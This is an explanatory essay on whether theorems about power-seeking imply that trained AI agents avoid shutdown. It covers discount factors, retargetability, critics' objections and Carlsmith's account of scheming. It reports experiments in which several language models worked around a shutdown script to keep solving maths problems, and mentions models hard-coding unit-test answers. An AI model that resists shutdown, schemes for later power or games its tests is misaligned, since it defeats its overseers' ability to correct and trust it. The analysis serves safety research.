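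Under average reward, only the states that the agent keeps visiting matter. Turner and colleagues describe each long-run pattern of visits, such as staying in one state forever or alternating between two, by how often the agent is in each state. Copies now have to match only in these patterns, not in how long the agent takes to reach them, so many more environments qualify. For example, a building with three similar rooms qualifies however long the corridors between them are.

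By Proposition 6.12, a state with access to more of these patterns has more POWER for most reward functions. By Theorem 6.13, average-reward optimal policies tend to end up in the larger of two sets of patterns, as long as neither set shares states with the remaining patterns. It follows (Corollary 6.14) that for most reward functions, an optimal policy doesn't stay forever in any one given state.

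The claim about shutdown follows from this corollary. Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, so an agent that doesn't end up there must never enter it. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score. The corollary implies less about ordinary states, because an agent can enter them and leave again. A robot may pause in the centre of a room even if it tends not to stay there for good.

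Theorem 6.13 predicts where an agent ends up but predicts individual actions along the way only at forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of patterns. Turner and colleagues expect forks to be common in environments with irreversible actions.

Turner and Tadepalli later proved a stronger version of the count. If one set of patterns contains n separate copies of another, at least n times as many permutations favour the larger set. For example, if an agent has three other states it can remain in, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three quarters of the permutations. This result is also about average reward.

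### From γ = 1 to values close to 1

An agent with γ = 0.999 discounts the future, so the average-reward results don't apply to it directly. Turner and colleagues extend the results on POWER using the fact that POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at every γ sufficiently close to 1. They don't say how close γ must be, which depends on the environment.

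They leave the same step for optimal actions to future work, but part of it follows from the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which optimal policies are also average-reward optimal. If every average-reward optimal policy for a reward function avoids shutdown, then so does every optimal policy when γ is above that function's threshold. A reward function has finitely many permutations, so one threshold below 1 works for all of them. But no single threshold below 1 works for every reward function, because when two final states give almost the same reward, waiting for the better one is optimal only if γ is extremely close to 1.

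| Result | Claim | γ | Condition on the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | states with more options tend to have more POWER | 0 to 1 | copy that matches step by step |
| Proposition 6.9 | keeping options open tends to seek POWER and to be optimal | 0 to 1 | copy that matches step by step, in separate regions |
| Proposition 6.12 | states with more long-run patterns tend to have more POWER | 1 | copy of the long-run patterns |
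| Theorem 6.13 | optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of patterns | 1, average reward | copy of the long-run patterns, no overlap with the rest |
| Corollary 6.14 | optimal policies tend not to end up in any one given state, such as shutdown | 1, average reward | another state to remain in |
| Lemma 5.3 (continuity) | strict POWER comparisons at γ = 1 still hold | close to 1 | none beyond a finite environment |
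| Conjecture, not proved | optimal policies tend to accumulate resources | close to 1 | not specified |

### How the POWER-seeking action changes with γ

Whether an action seeks POWER can depend on the discount factor. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) analyzes both ends of the range. At γ = 0, if rewards are independent and actions have deterministic outcomes, the most POWER-seeking action leads to the state with the most immediate successors, because only the next reward counts and options further away don't add POWER.

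At γ = 1, no action can raise the agent's expected POWER, because the agent already has access to everything it could reach later and delay does not reduce the value of reaching it. No action is therefore more POWER-seeking than staying in place, if the agent can do so. If it has to move, the most POWER-seeking action is the one that best preserves its long-run options.

For values in between, Turner gives a formula for delays. Suppose the agent must take ℓ steps without any choice before it reaches a state s′. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER at the start is

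(1 − γ^ℓ) × 1/2 + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′, γ)

Suppose one door leads to a lobby with three exits that all lead to the same dead end. Another door leads to a 100-step corridor, then a hall with three rooms in which the agent can stay. The POWER of the lobby is 1/2 + (1 − γ)/4, and that of the corridor's entrance is 1/2 + γ¹⁰⁰/4. At γ = 0.9, the lobby has more POWER (0.525 versus 0.500). At γ = 0.99, the corridor's entrance has more (0.592 versus 0.503). The two are equal when γ is about 0.967.

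Actions the agent can easily undo have little effect on POWER when γ is high. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and all rewards are between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Large differences in POWER for a farsighted agent therefore come from actions that are slow or impossible to reverse, such as shutdown.

Turner also states that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing above some γ below 1. The proof relies on continuity, but continuity alone doesn't rule out infinitely many reversals in the ranking as γ approaches 1, so the proof needs a further argument.

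Optimal behaviour can also differ from POWER-seeking at low γ. In one of Turner's small environments, going right leads to more POWER at every γ above 0. But when γ = 0.12 and the reward distribution favours high values, going up is optimal with about 91% probability.

### An illustration with shutdown

An invented example shows how much the average-reward result can weaken when γ is below 1. Shutdown gives the agent a random reward r between 0 and 1 at every step, forever. The alternative gives nothing for k steps, after which the agent picks M, the best of n random rewards of the same kind, and receives it at every step.

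The discounted return is r/(1 − γ) for shutdown and γᵏM/(1 − γ) for the alternative, so the alternative is better when r is less than γᵏM. For a given M, this happens with probability γᵏM, because r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the alternative is optimal with probability

γᵏ × n/(n + 1)

The table gives this probability for ten options that are 100 steps away. The last column gives it for a variant in which each step on the way has its own random reward between 0 and 1.

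| γ | Alternative optimal, nothing paid on the way | Alternative optimal, random rewards on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 65% |
| 0.997 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.999 | 82% | 87% |
| 1 (average reward) | 91% | 91% |

At γ = 1, the delay has no effect and the alternative is optimal in ten cases out of eleven. At γ = 0.99, shutdown is optimal in two thirds of cases if the agent receives no reward while waiting. The probability that the alternative is optimal stays below 37% however many options are added. With ten options, the alternative is optimal in more than half of cases only if the delay is at most 59 steps at γ = 0.99, 198 steps at 0.997, or 597 steps at 0.999.

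Shutdown is the more common choice at γ = 0.99 because the agent receives no reward during the wait. If the states along the way have random rewards instead, the probability of avoiding shutdown is (1 − γᵏ)/2 + γᵏn/(n + 1), which is never below one half. A lower γ then weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown but doesn't reverse it. This variant is closer to the way Turner and colleagues count, since they permute the rewards of all states, including those along the way.

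### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and consider any process that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The process is retargetable from A to B if some fixed permutation of the parameter reverses every choice of A over B. If n permutations do this and always produce different parameters, then at least n times as many versions of the parameter lead to B as to A.

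This theorem contains no γ. It covers agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, accept any outcome above a threshold, or even minimize reward. In the Pac-Man example, a reward-minimizing player also survives in four of the six cases. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its reward function, because that agent isn't retargetable.

It also matters whether the reward applies to immediate actions or to later outcomes. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge begins with a choice of five actions. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, as an agent with γ = 0 does, chooses one of the other four for most reward functions, and dies. Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with an agent that maximizes a reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside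 the first room than inside it, so this agent tends to survive and leave the room.

The learning algorithm has to be good enough to respond to a change in reward. DQN never got the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items couldn't make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that DQN isn't retargetable in this way, and they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because they can find and reach more outcomes.

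A low γ can also prevent retargeting. In the shutdown example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the best alternative gives 0.5 per step after 100 steps with no reward. Swapping the two rewards gives shutdown 0.5 and the alternative 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the delayed 0.9 is equivalent to an immediate 0.33 per step, so an optimal agent still shuts down. At γ = 0.999, it is equivalent to 0.81, and the agent avoids shutdown. γ does not appear in the theorem, but whether a particular agent meets the theorem's condition can still depend on it.

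### Goals learned in training

The theorems so far count over all permutations of a reward function, but training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only training-compatible goals, which are those for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the goal an agent learns is a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used.

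One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Training was therefore compatible with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue. They assume it can't get from there to any state it visited in training, so the rewards of the states it can reach don't affect whether a goal is training-compatible. If shutdown is optimal under one compatible goal, they swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. This gives another compatible goal, under which the agent avoids shutdown. If the swap works for n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 91% for ten states.

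The proof requires γ to be high enough that the agent's discounted visits to the other state add up to more than 1. If the agent arrives after d steps and stays, the visits add up to γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 for d up to 59 at γ = 0.95, 459 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. As γ rises, more states meet the condition, and the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown increases.

These delays are long because the shutdown state gives reward only once in this model, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it gives reward at every step forever. This difference can matter more than γ. With ten options after 100 steps without reward and γ = 0.99, avoiding shutdown is optimal in 33% of cases if shutdown gives reward forever, but in practically all cases if it gives reward once. At γ = 0.95, the figures are 0.5% and 11%.

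Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. An agent receiving negative rewards could prefer shutdown because that would end them. They also assume that training selects at random among the compatible goals, and their model uses a single γ for both the environment and the learned goal. Engineers often choose γ to make training work better, so a learned goal need not have the same time preference.

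### Arguments that don't use discounted rewards

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids discounting by giving the agent a utility for each final outcome of a finite decision tree. Power is still useful for a wide range of goals in this setting. But Tarsney also proves that, without information about an agent's goals, its options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. Tarsney argues that the general usefulness of power better predicts an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

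Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems concern an agent that can change the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the agent will try to prevent the press if it expects to do better by continuing, and try to cause it if it expects to do better by shutting down. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), patience can strengthen the incentive to interfere with the button in these theorems.

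## Whether the theorems apply to these training setups

A discount factor near 1 isn't enough to show that a trained system tends to avoid shutdown. The average-reward result of Turner and colleagues also depends on the policy, the environment and the rewards. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The trained policy is optimal for its reward function.
2. γ is high enough, in this environment, for optimal policies to be average-reward optimal.
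3. The process continues without end.
4. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully.
5. The reward function resembles most of its permutations.

If all five hold, and avoiding shutdown is optimal for most permutations, then the system probably avoids shutdown.

The agent must also be able to affect whether it shuts down. Turner and colleagues include this condition when they write that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". In many training environments it isn't possible. For example, an agent in AppWorld can't change its 50-turn limit.

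How well the theorems' assumptions hold depends on whether the system is an Atari agent, a language model trained on single responses that each get one final score, or a language-model agent trained on the outcomes of multi-turn tasks.

### Policies that fall short of optimal

None of these systems is optimal. Agent57 beats the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games but doesn't get the highest possible scores, and the best AppWorld agent of Ma and colleagues fails about a fifth of its test tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in large environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but don't prove it.

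The best reply replaces optimality with retargetability, the weaker condition that changing the reward function changes the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate it with a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the reward depends only on the items the player holds at the end. Suppose a training algorithm can explore three rooms beyond the first, and one of them contains a sword. If the agent stays in the first room and takes the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. If the two values are swapped, the agent leaves to get the sword. The algorithm only has to be able to reach both items, not find the best policy in the whole game.

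Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that procedures approaching optimal behaviour show the same tendencies after a finite amount of training. Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly updates value estimates until they are exact. The effect of its arbitrary starting values fades with each round.

Whether a language model is retargetable depends on which rewards are permuted. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 10,000 tokens. A reward for only one of them wouldn't change the model, because training would never sample that text. The algorithm therefore can't respond to most permutations of rewards over whole texts, just as DQN couldn't respond to rewards outside the first room. It can respond to changes in which broad features are rewarded, such as which tests a program has to pass. Retargetability is plausible for those few features, but there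 are far fewer ways to permute rewards over them.

### High enough for which delay

Nobody has calculated the Blackwell discount factor of a full Atari game, so the second premise can only be checked roughly. In the earlier example with ten alternatives to shutdown and no reward on the way to them, avoiding shutdown is optimal in more than half of cases for delays of up to 59 steps at γ = 0.99, or 4 seconds of Atari play. The limit is 13 seconds at γ = 0.997 and about six and a half minutes at γ = 0.9999. Even γ = 0.99 is high enough for dodging a ghost, which pays off within seconds, but it is too low for a sacrifice that pays off minutes later.

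At γ = 1, the usual value when training on single responses, delay doesn't reduce a reward's weight. For agents trained on task outcomes, the effect of a lower γ depends on the kind of reward.

Suppose the final reward can be anything between 0 and 1. Stopping now gives a random reward, while continuing for k turns gives the best of ten such rewards. The probability that continuing is optimal is γᵏ × 10/11, the same as in the earlier example. At γ = 0.95, this probability is above one half only for delays of up to 11 turns.

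A low γ matters less when the reward is pass-or-fail. If stopping now means certain failure, then stopping is worth 0, while continuing is worth γᵏ times the chance of success, which is positive for any γ above 0. So even at γ = 0.4, an optimal agent that still has a chance of success avoids a shutdown that would leave its task undone, if it can. Discounting can reverse this choice only if the unfinished work might already pass.

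### Treating a finite episode as endless

All three systems train in episodes that end, whereas the average-reward theorems concern processes that never end. This difference does not matter for one common kind of training. The following argument derives this from the definitions, but Turner and colleagues do not state the result.

Suppose an episode can end in any of several final states, and the only reward is R(z) for ending in state z. If a policy reaches z with probability p(z), its expected return at γ = 1 is

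J = Σ p(z) R(z)

Now suppose that the environment doesn't reset. It stays in z forever and gives R(z) again at every step. If the episode took T steps without reward, the average reward over the first N steps is

(N − T)/N × R(z)

For a 50-step episode, this is 95% of R(z) after 1,000 steps and 99.995% after a million. In the limit, it equals R(z). Averaging over the possible final states gives Σ p(z) R(z) again, so both objectives give every policy the same value.

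Turner and Tadepalli nearly make this argument. They describe agents that maximize the utility of a terminal state and note that the earlier paper calls this average-reward optimality.

The equivalence between average reward and return holds only under three conditions. First, the final state must keep giving its reward at every later step. If it gives 0 forever, as in the usual textbook convention, every policy has an average reward of 0, so the average can't be used to rank policies. Second, there must be no rewards or penalties before the final state, because they count toward the return but not the long-run average. A per-token KL penalty or a per-turn progress reward therefore breaks the equivalence. Third, γ must be 1, because discounting makes the return depend on how long the episode takes.

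#### Choices within the episode

Under these conditions, Theorem 6.13 can apply to choices within an episode. Each final state counts as a separate long-run pattern, so optimal policies tend to end in the larger of two sets of final states.

Suppose an agent can make one possible edit to each of ten files or leave the file alone, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 final states. Stopping immediately leaves every file unchanged, while continuing can lead to any of the other 1,023 states. When all the rewards differ, stopping immediately is optimal for only 1 in 1,024 permutations of the rewards. The count includes only permutations among final states, because moving a reward to an earlier state would reward the agent before it stops.

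By the same reasoning, under most permutations of the reward function, an optimal agent avoids actions that rule out outcomes before the work is done, such as deleting a needed file or accepting a shutdown in turn 5.

The theorem doesn't cover what happens after the reset. Suppose two policies leave the files in the same final state, but one also prevents operators from switching the system off an hour later. Both policies get the same return, because the check is over by then. The endless repetition of the final state is a mathematical device and doesn't represent continued survival. The agent also has no reason to prolong an episode, since the same result earns the same return in turn 12 as in turn 50. Whether training could still produce goals that extend beyond the episode is a separate question.

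#### What the result means for a single response

For a model that writes one response, the only action that resembles shutdown is writing the marker that ends the text. If the model writes this marker first, the only possible result is an empty response. Any other first token leaves a huge number of possible responses, so under most permutations an optimal model doesn't start with the end marker.

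This is hardly a sign of danger, since almost any useful task requires a non-empty answer. If the only limit is on length, every ordinary token leaves the same number of possible continuations, whether it begins a recipe or a plan to copy the model to another computer, so the model can't gain options within the episode by choosing one ordinary token over another, only by not ending the text.

#### Why Atari agents avoid dying

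The equivalence doesn't cover most Atari games, because players earn points throughout. Atari agents still learn to avoid dying, because points are usually positive and the agent gets none after the game ends.

Subtracting a constant from the rewards can change which policy is best when episodes end. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 points per step for 100 steps if it survives and nothing if it dies immediately. At γ = 0.99, survival is worth 31.7 points. If the designer subtracts 1 point from every step, survival is worth −31.7 and dying immediately is still worth 0, so the optimal agent dies. In an endless process, the same subtraction would also apply to the steps after death and wouldn't change which policy is best.

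In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, each "game over" screen has its own reward, which the permutations can raise or lower. In ordinary Atari training, the reward after the game ends is always 0. Agents trained this way may behave as the theorem predicts, but the sign of their rewards explains this behavior better than the number of screens they can reach.

### Hidden states and random results

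An emulated game has finitely many states, but the agent doesn't always see all that matters, as with the blinking lasers in Space Invaders.

The assumption of finite, fully observed states fits single responses best, because the model can read all the text so far and a length limit keeps the number of states finite.

An agent with tools sees much less of the state. It can't see the contents of a file it hasn't opened, and summaries may have omitted parts of its own history. Defining the state as the full transcript formally satisfies the assumption that the state is fully observed, but an agent that sees only its last two steps can't follow a policy that depends on the whole transcript.

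Randomness is a further problem because Corollary 6.14 requires that the agent can reach, with certainty, at least one permanent state other than shutdown. Suppose stopping leads to one final state, continuing leads to one of two others by a coin flip, and the three states have rewards of 10, 9 and 0 in some order. Stopping is better if its reward is 10, because the other two average 4.5, or if its reward is 9, because the other two average 5. Stopping is therefore optimal in four of the six permutations. Continuing can lead to more final states, but this does not make it optimal more often because the agent cannot choose between them.

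Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their theorem's conditions hard to meet. Turner and Tadepalli's result doesn't require a fully observed environment, but they don't yet see how to apply it to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

### Rewards that engineers choose

The last premise is the hardest to defend for rewards that engineers write, because they don't draw a reward function at random from its permutations. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives.

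Counting permutations is unnecessary when the reward function is known. If a task requires edits to ten files, the check fails when the agent stops early, so an optimal agent continues. If a task tests whether the agent stops on request, the check passes only when it stops. The second reward function may be only 1 in 1,024 permutations, but the engineer chose it on purpose.

| Premise | Atari agent | Model trained on single responses | Agent trained on task outcomes |
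|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | no | no | no |
| γ high enough | for dangers seconds away, but often not for delays of minutes | yes, at γ = 1 | yes at γ = 1; below that, it depends on the delay and the reward |
| Endless process | no | no, but equivalent if the final score is the only reward | no, but equivalent at γ = 1 if the outcome is the only reward |
| Finite, fully observed states | finite, not always fully observed | yes | finite within the limits of an episode, only partly observed |
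| Typical reward function | no, but the usual score favours survival anyway | no | no, but most checks require finished work |
| Behaviour that the argument supports | avoiding death, mainly because points are positive | not giving an empty response | not stopping before the task is done |

The theorems are most relevant to agents trained on task outcomes, because those agents can take actions that make later results unreachable. Even for these agents, the argument supports only a tendency to avoid interruption before an episode ends.

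### From shutdown to disempowerment

Thorstad raises three objections that would matter even if all five premises held. One is that the theorems concern the wrong claim. The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on agents that would permanently disempower humanity to reach their goals. Shutdown avoidance explains why people might be unable to stop such an agent, but not why it would have goals that lead it to do this.

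Thorstad considers two ways to close this gap. One is to argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open and would take them from people. But an agent may value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could remove options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

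The other way is to rely on the formal definition of POWER, but POWER measures only how well an agent can achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek it to benefit humanity or protect whales.

Turner and colleagues largely concede this point. Their claim about resources is only a conjecture, and they say that no formal account yet explains when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. Tarsney defends part of the case for instrumental convergence but doesn't try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against the claim of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim about shutdown.

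The finite horizon is another difference between these training setups and the setting of the theorems. In an episode of 50 turns, resources are useful only if they improve the result by turn 50. An agent that edits ten files might gain from more memory or a longer time limit, but not from a factory that would take a year to build.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each one, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the rest of the environment has 10 states in which the agent can remain and Dreamland has 990, the best state is in Dreamland for 99% of permutations at γ = 1. The reasoning that predicts shutdown avoidance therefore also predicts that most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there.

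If the prediction is right, engineers could make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis too.

The best available reply is in *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay on Turner's website. It addresses a similar worry, that one state might really be a million states that only look alike to people. It argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the states, so a critic can't multiply them at will. Counting shutdown as a thousand states changes nothing if the agent can't tell them apart.

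This reply rules out arbitrary redescriptions, but Thorstad can build a Dreamland that the agent does distinguish, and this is easy with language-model agents. Suppose an agent receives a request to shut down. If it complies, it may write a farewell of 1,000 tokens, and if it refuses, it has only 500 tokens left for its task. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible farewells and 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to continue the task. Complying is then optimal for nearly all permutations of rewards over transcripts, even though nobody would expect a longer farewell to make agents more obedient.

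Counting only the differences that affect the reward avoids this result, but it also removes most of the states. A pass-or-fail check leaves only two outcomes to count, one pass and one fail, so the count favours neither.

### What a count of permutations predicts

The remaining objection is that permutations of an agent's values don't show what that agent will do. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. This agent shuts down, even though most permutations of its values would favour something else.

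The count of permutations would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values. Thorstad doubts that this is true of agents that learn from reasonable training. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Each of these options adds permutations under which a crime is the best choice, but having the options doesn't make the person much more likely to commit a crime.

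One possible reply is that the count can be lopsided enough to matter even if training favours some goals. In the example with ten files, stopping immediately is best under 1 of 1,024 equally likely goals. If training made that goal 100 times as likely as each of the others, its probability would be about 9%. It would have to be 1,023 times as likely to reach 50%.

However, training can produce outcomes with much longer odds than that. Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about networks that learn to add four-digit numbers. A vast number of functions fit the training examples perfectly, and almost all of them give wrong answers to new problems. Judging by a simple count, we would expect networks to fail on new problems, yet they learn to add. The number of goals compatible with training therefore doesn't show how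 likely training is to produce each one.

Turner also applies this criticism to both power-seeking papers by name, writing "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments." But the essay is about models with ordinary pretraining and light RLHF, and it explicitly excludes training meant to make a model agentic and autonomous. Asked in the comments about very long training on task outcomes, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency.

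#### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer Thorstad by counting only training-compatible goals, but they assume that these goals are all equally likely. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that their result replaces one idealized assumption, optimality, with another, compatibility with training.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Suppose an agent has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake. If all goals compatible with its training were equally likely, the chance that it leaves the snake alone would be at most one half, and lower if there were more ways to misbehave. Real language models apply what they have learned about theft and snakes to new cases. Thorstad argues that they can do the same with shutdown requests, especially urgent ones backed by good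 reasons.

Turner and Tadepalli add that their result is less worrying if only immediate actions are retargetable, and not worrying if the agent shares human interests. For example, a map-making robot should avoid being switched off by accident.

### Models that ignored a shutdown warning

Experiments can test shutdown avoidance without counting permutations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned them that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

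The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. The episode argument allows this kind of shutdown avoidance, because the models had a task that shutdown would have left unfinished, and they could prevent that within the episode.

Resistance dropped sharply when the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. The models and their training were the same, so neither γ nor a fixed count of reward functions can explain the change. A better explanation is that the instruction changed what counted as doing the task well. In the derivation's terms, a transcript that includes a request to stop is a different final state from one that doesn't, and it can have a different reward.

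Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since it covers a single harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to run the command for the next problem, and all three stopped resisting. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing this, so the result better fits models trying to finish a task than models trying to stay on.

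## Whether trained models care beyond the training episode

Training an agent on 50-turn episodes limits which rewards count, but doesn't by itself limit how far ahead the agent's goals reach. A model has a goal, in the sense used here, if it adapts its actions to circumstances to bring about a particular result. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares this with human evolution. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence events on that scale.

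### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, though it may be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns results after that period. For example, an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn to pursue as many coins as possible over all time.

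The incentivized episode may differ from the unit that engineers call an episode, such as a game or a conversation. In pre-training, for instance, a language model predicts one token at a time, but the incentivized episode is longer than a single prediction. The network reuses its calculations for earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, and training adjusts those calculations to help with the later predictions too.

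If γ is 0, the incentivized episode should be a single step, but experiments show that this isn't always true.

### Agents with γ = 0 that act for later rewards

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents with γ = 0 in a game with two actions, cooperate and defect. The reward depends on the agent's current and previous actions.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
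|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. Cooperating is therefore better only if γ exceeds 0.5, and an agent with γ = 0 should always defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient method did so almost without exception.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. In large populations, agents often cooperated more than they defected, even though each agent's own updates still used γ = 0. Agents that had been cooperating had higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them more often.

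Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared agents after every step, so a longer horizon can't explain it. The correlation between an agent's successive actions can. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step earlier too, so cooperating agents tend to have higher rewards at any given moment.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, can produce the same behaviour without an outer loop. With γ = 0, it continued to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The first defection after a run of cooperation gives a reward of 0.5, but repeated defections give −0.5. The estimated value of defecting therefore falls soon after the agent starts defecting, and the agent returns to cooperating.

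Krueger and colleagues mostly removed the effect by rotating agents through separate copies of the game, so that when an agent cooperated, a different agent benefited. The same remedy didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There the outer loop made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests faster and by more.

Keeping the best of several trained versions is also a simple outer loop. Engineers who compare the versions on results from later episodes can favour behaviour that no version's own training rewarded. Carlsmith notes that such selection may be much weaker than the pressure from gradient descent. But the experiments show that setting γ = 0 in the code doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

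### Reward as a training signal or as a goal

Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model need not aim at reward, even within the incentivized episode. Policy gradient training uses reward only to adjust the network's weights, so the network need not represent the reward or γ. A model trained with γ = 0.95 per turn might finish tasks quickly because training reinforced quick habits more strongly, without valuing a result 5% less for each turn of delay.

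Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A language model that hard-codes the expected answers to unit tests doesn't necessarily meet this definition. It gets reward for a solution nobody intended, but it could have learned to do this without valuing reward itself.

The essay covers only model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO, which don't need to predict reward to choose an action. MuZero's search compares predicted rewards, so reward directly affects its choices. On Atari, the discount factor γ also directly affects them.

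Carlsmith agrees that a model trained on reward need not have reward as its goal, but he considers a goal close to reward within the episode a natural first guess, because such a goal leads to high reward in every training situation. If a model has a different goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, engineers can add tasks in which curiosity lowers the reward, and training will then penalize that goal.

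Researchers select training methods for the reward they achieve. In the discussion of the post *Reward is the optimization target*, one participant considered whether this selection could produce policies that care about reward, and concluded that it is probably too weak to do so.

A model that pursues only the current episode's reward has no reason to influence anything after the episode ends, but a model with a different goal might. Carlsmith warns against assuming that a model that wants reward must want it over all time.

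### Arguments for and against beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith's basic argument for expecting beyond-episode goals is that goals don't normally have a time limit. If a model has five minutes for each maths problem in training, it may learn the goal of solving the problem, and that goal still applies after five minutes.

A model may also learn a limit in the wrong units. If every training task allows 100 clicks, the model may learn to finish within 100 clicks. Those 100 clicks could take minutes in a simulator but days in an office where the model has to wait for replies.

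A long-term goal could also form late. Training might first produce a loose set of habits that favour collecting coins. When the model later reasons about what these habits have in common, it might arrive at the general goal of collecting as many coins as possible. Carlsmith doubts this is a reliable prediction, since many people never examine their goals this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

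The main argument against models developing beyond-episode goals is that training never directly encourages such goals, and it penalizes them whenever they reduce reward within the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. The model gets no reward, so training makes such letters less likely. Engineers can also test for these goals by offering an agent a few coins now or many coins after the episode, and penalize it if it waits.

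This test is more reliable before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might take the coins now to protect its goal from further changes. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it seeks high reward in training as part of a strategy to gain power later.

Scheming would earn high reward, so gradient descent might extend a model's goals further into the future because longer-term goals lead to scheming. But gradient descent changes a network in tiny steps, each of which has to raise the reward. Extending a goal by a few minutes may give the model no reason to scheme, so the first step may not raise the reward. Carlsmith finds this objection plausible but not decisive.

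Longer episodes probably raise the risk somewhat, because a model trained on month-long tasks gets practice in reasoning about distant consequences, but they give no direct reward for influencing the next century. Developers may also want models to have some concern for the distant future. For example, a chatbot whose training episode ends with its reply should still refuse to help build a bomb that wouldn't go off for ten years.

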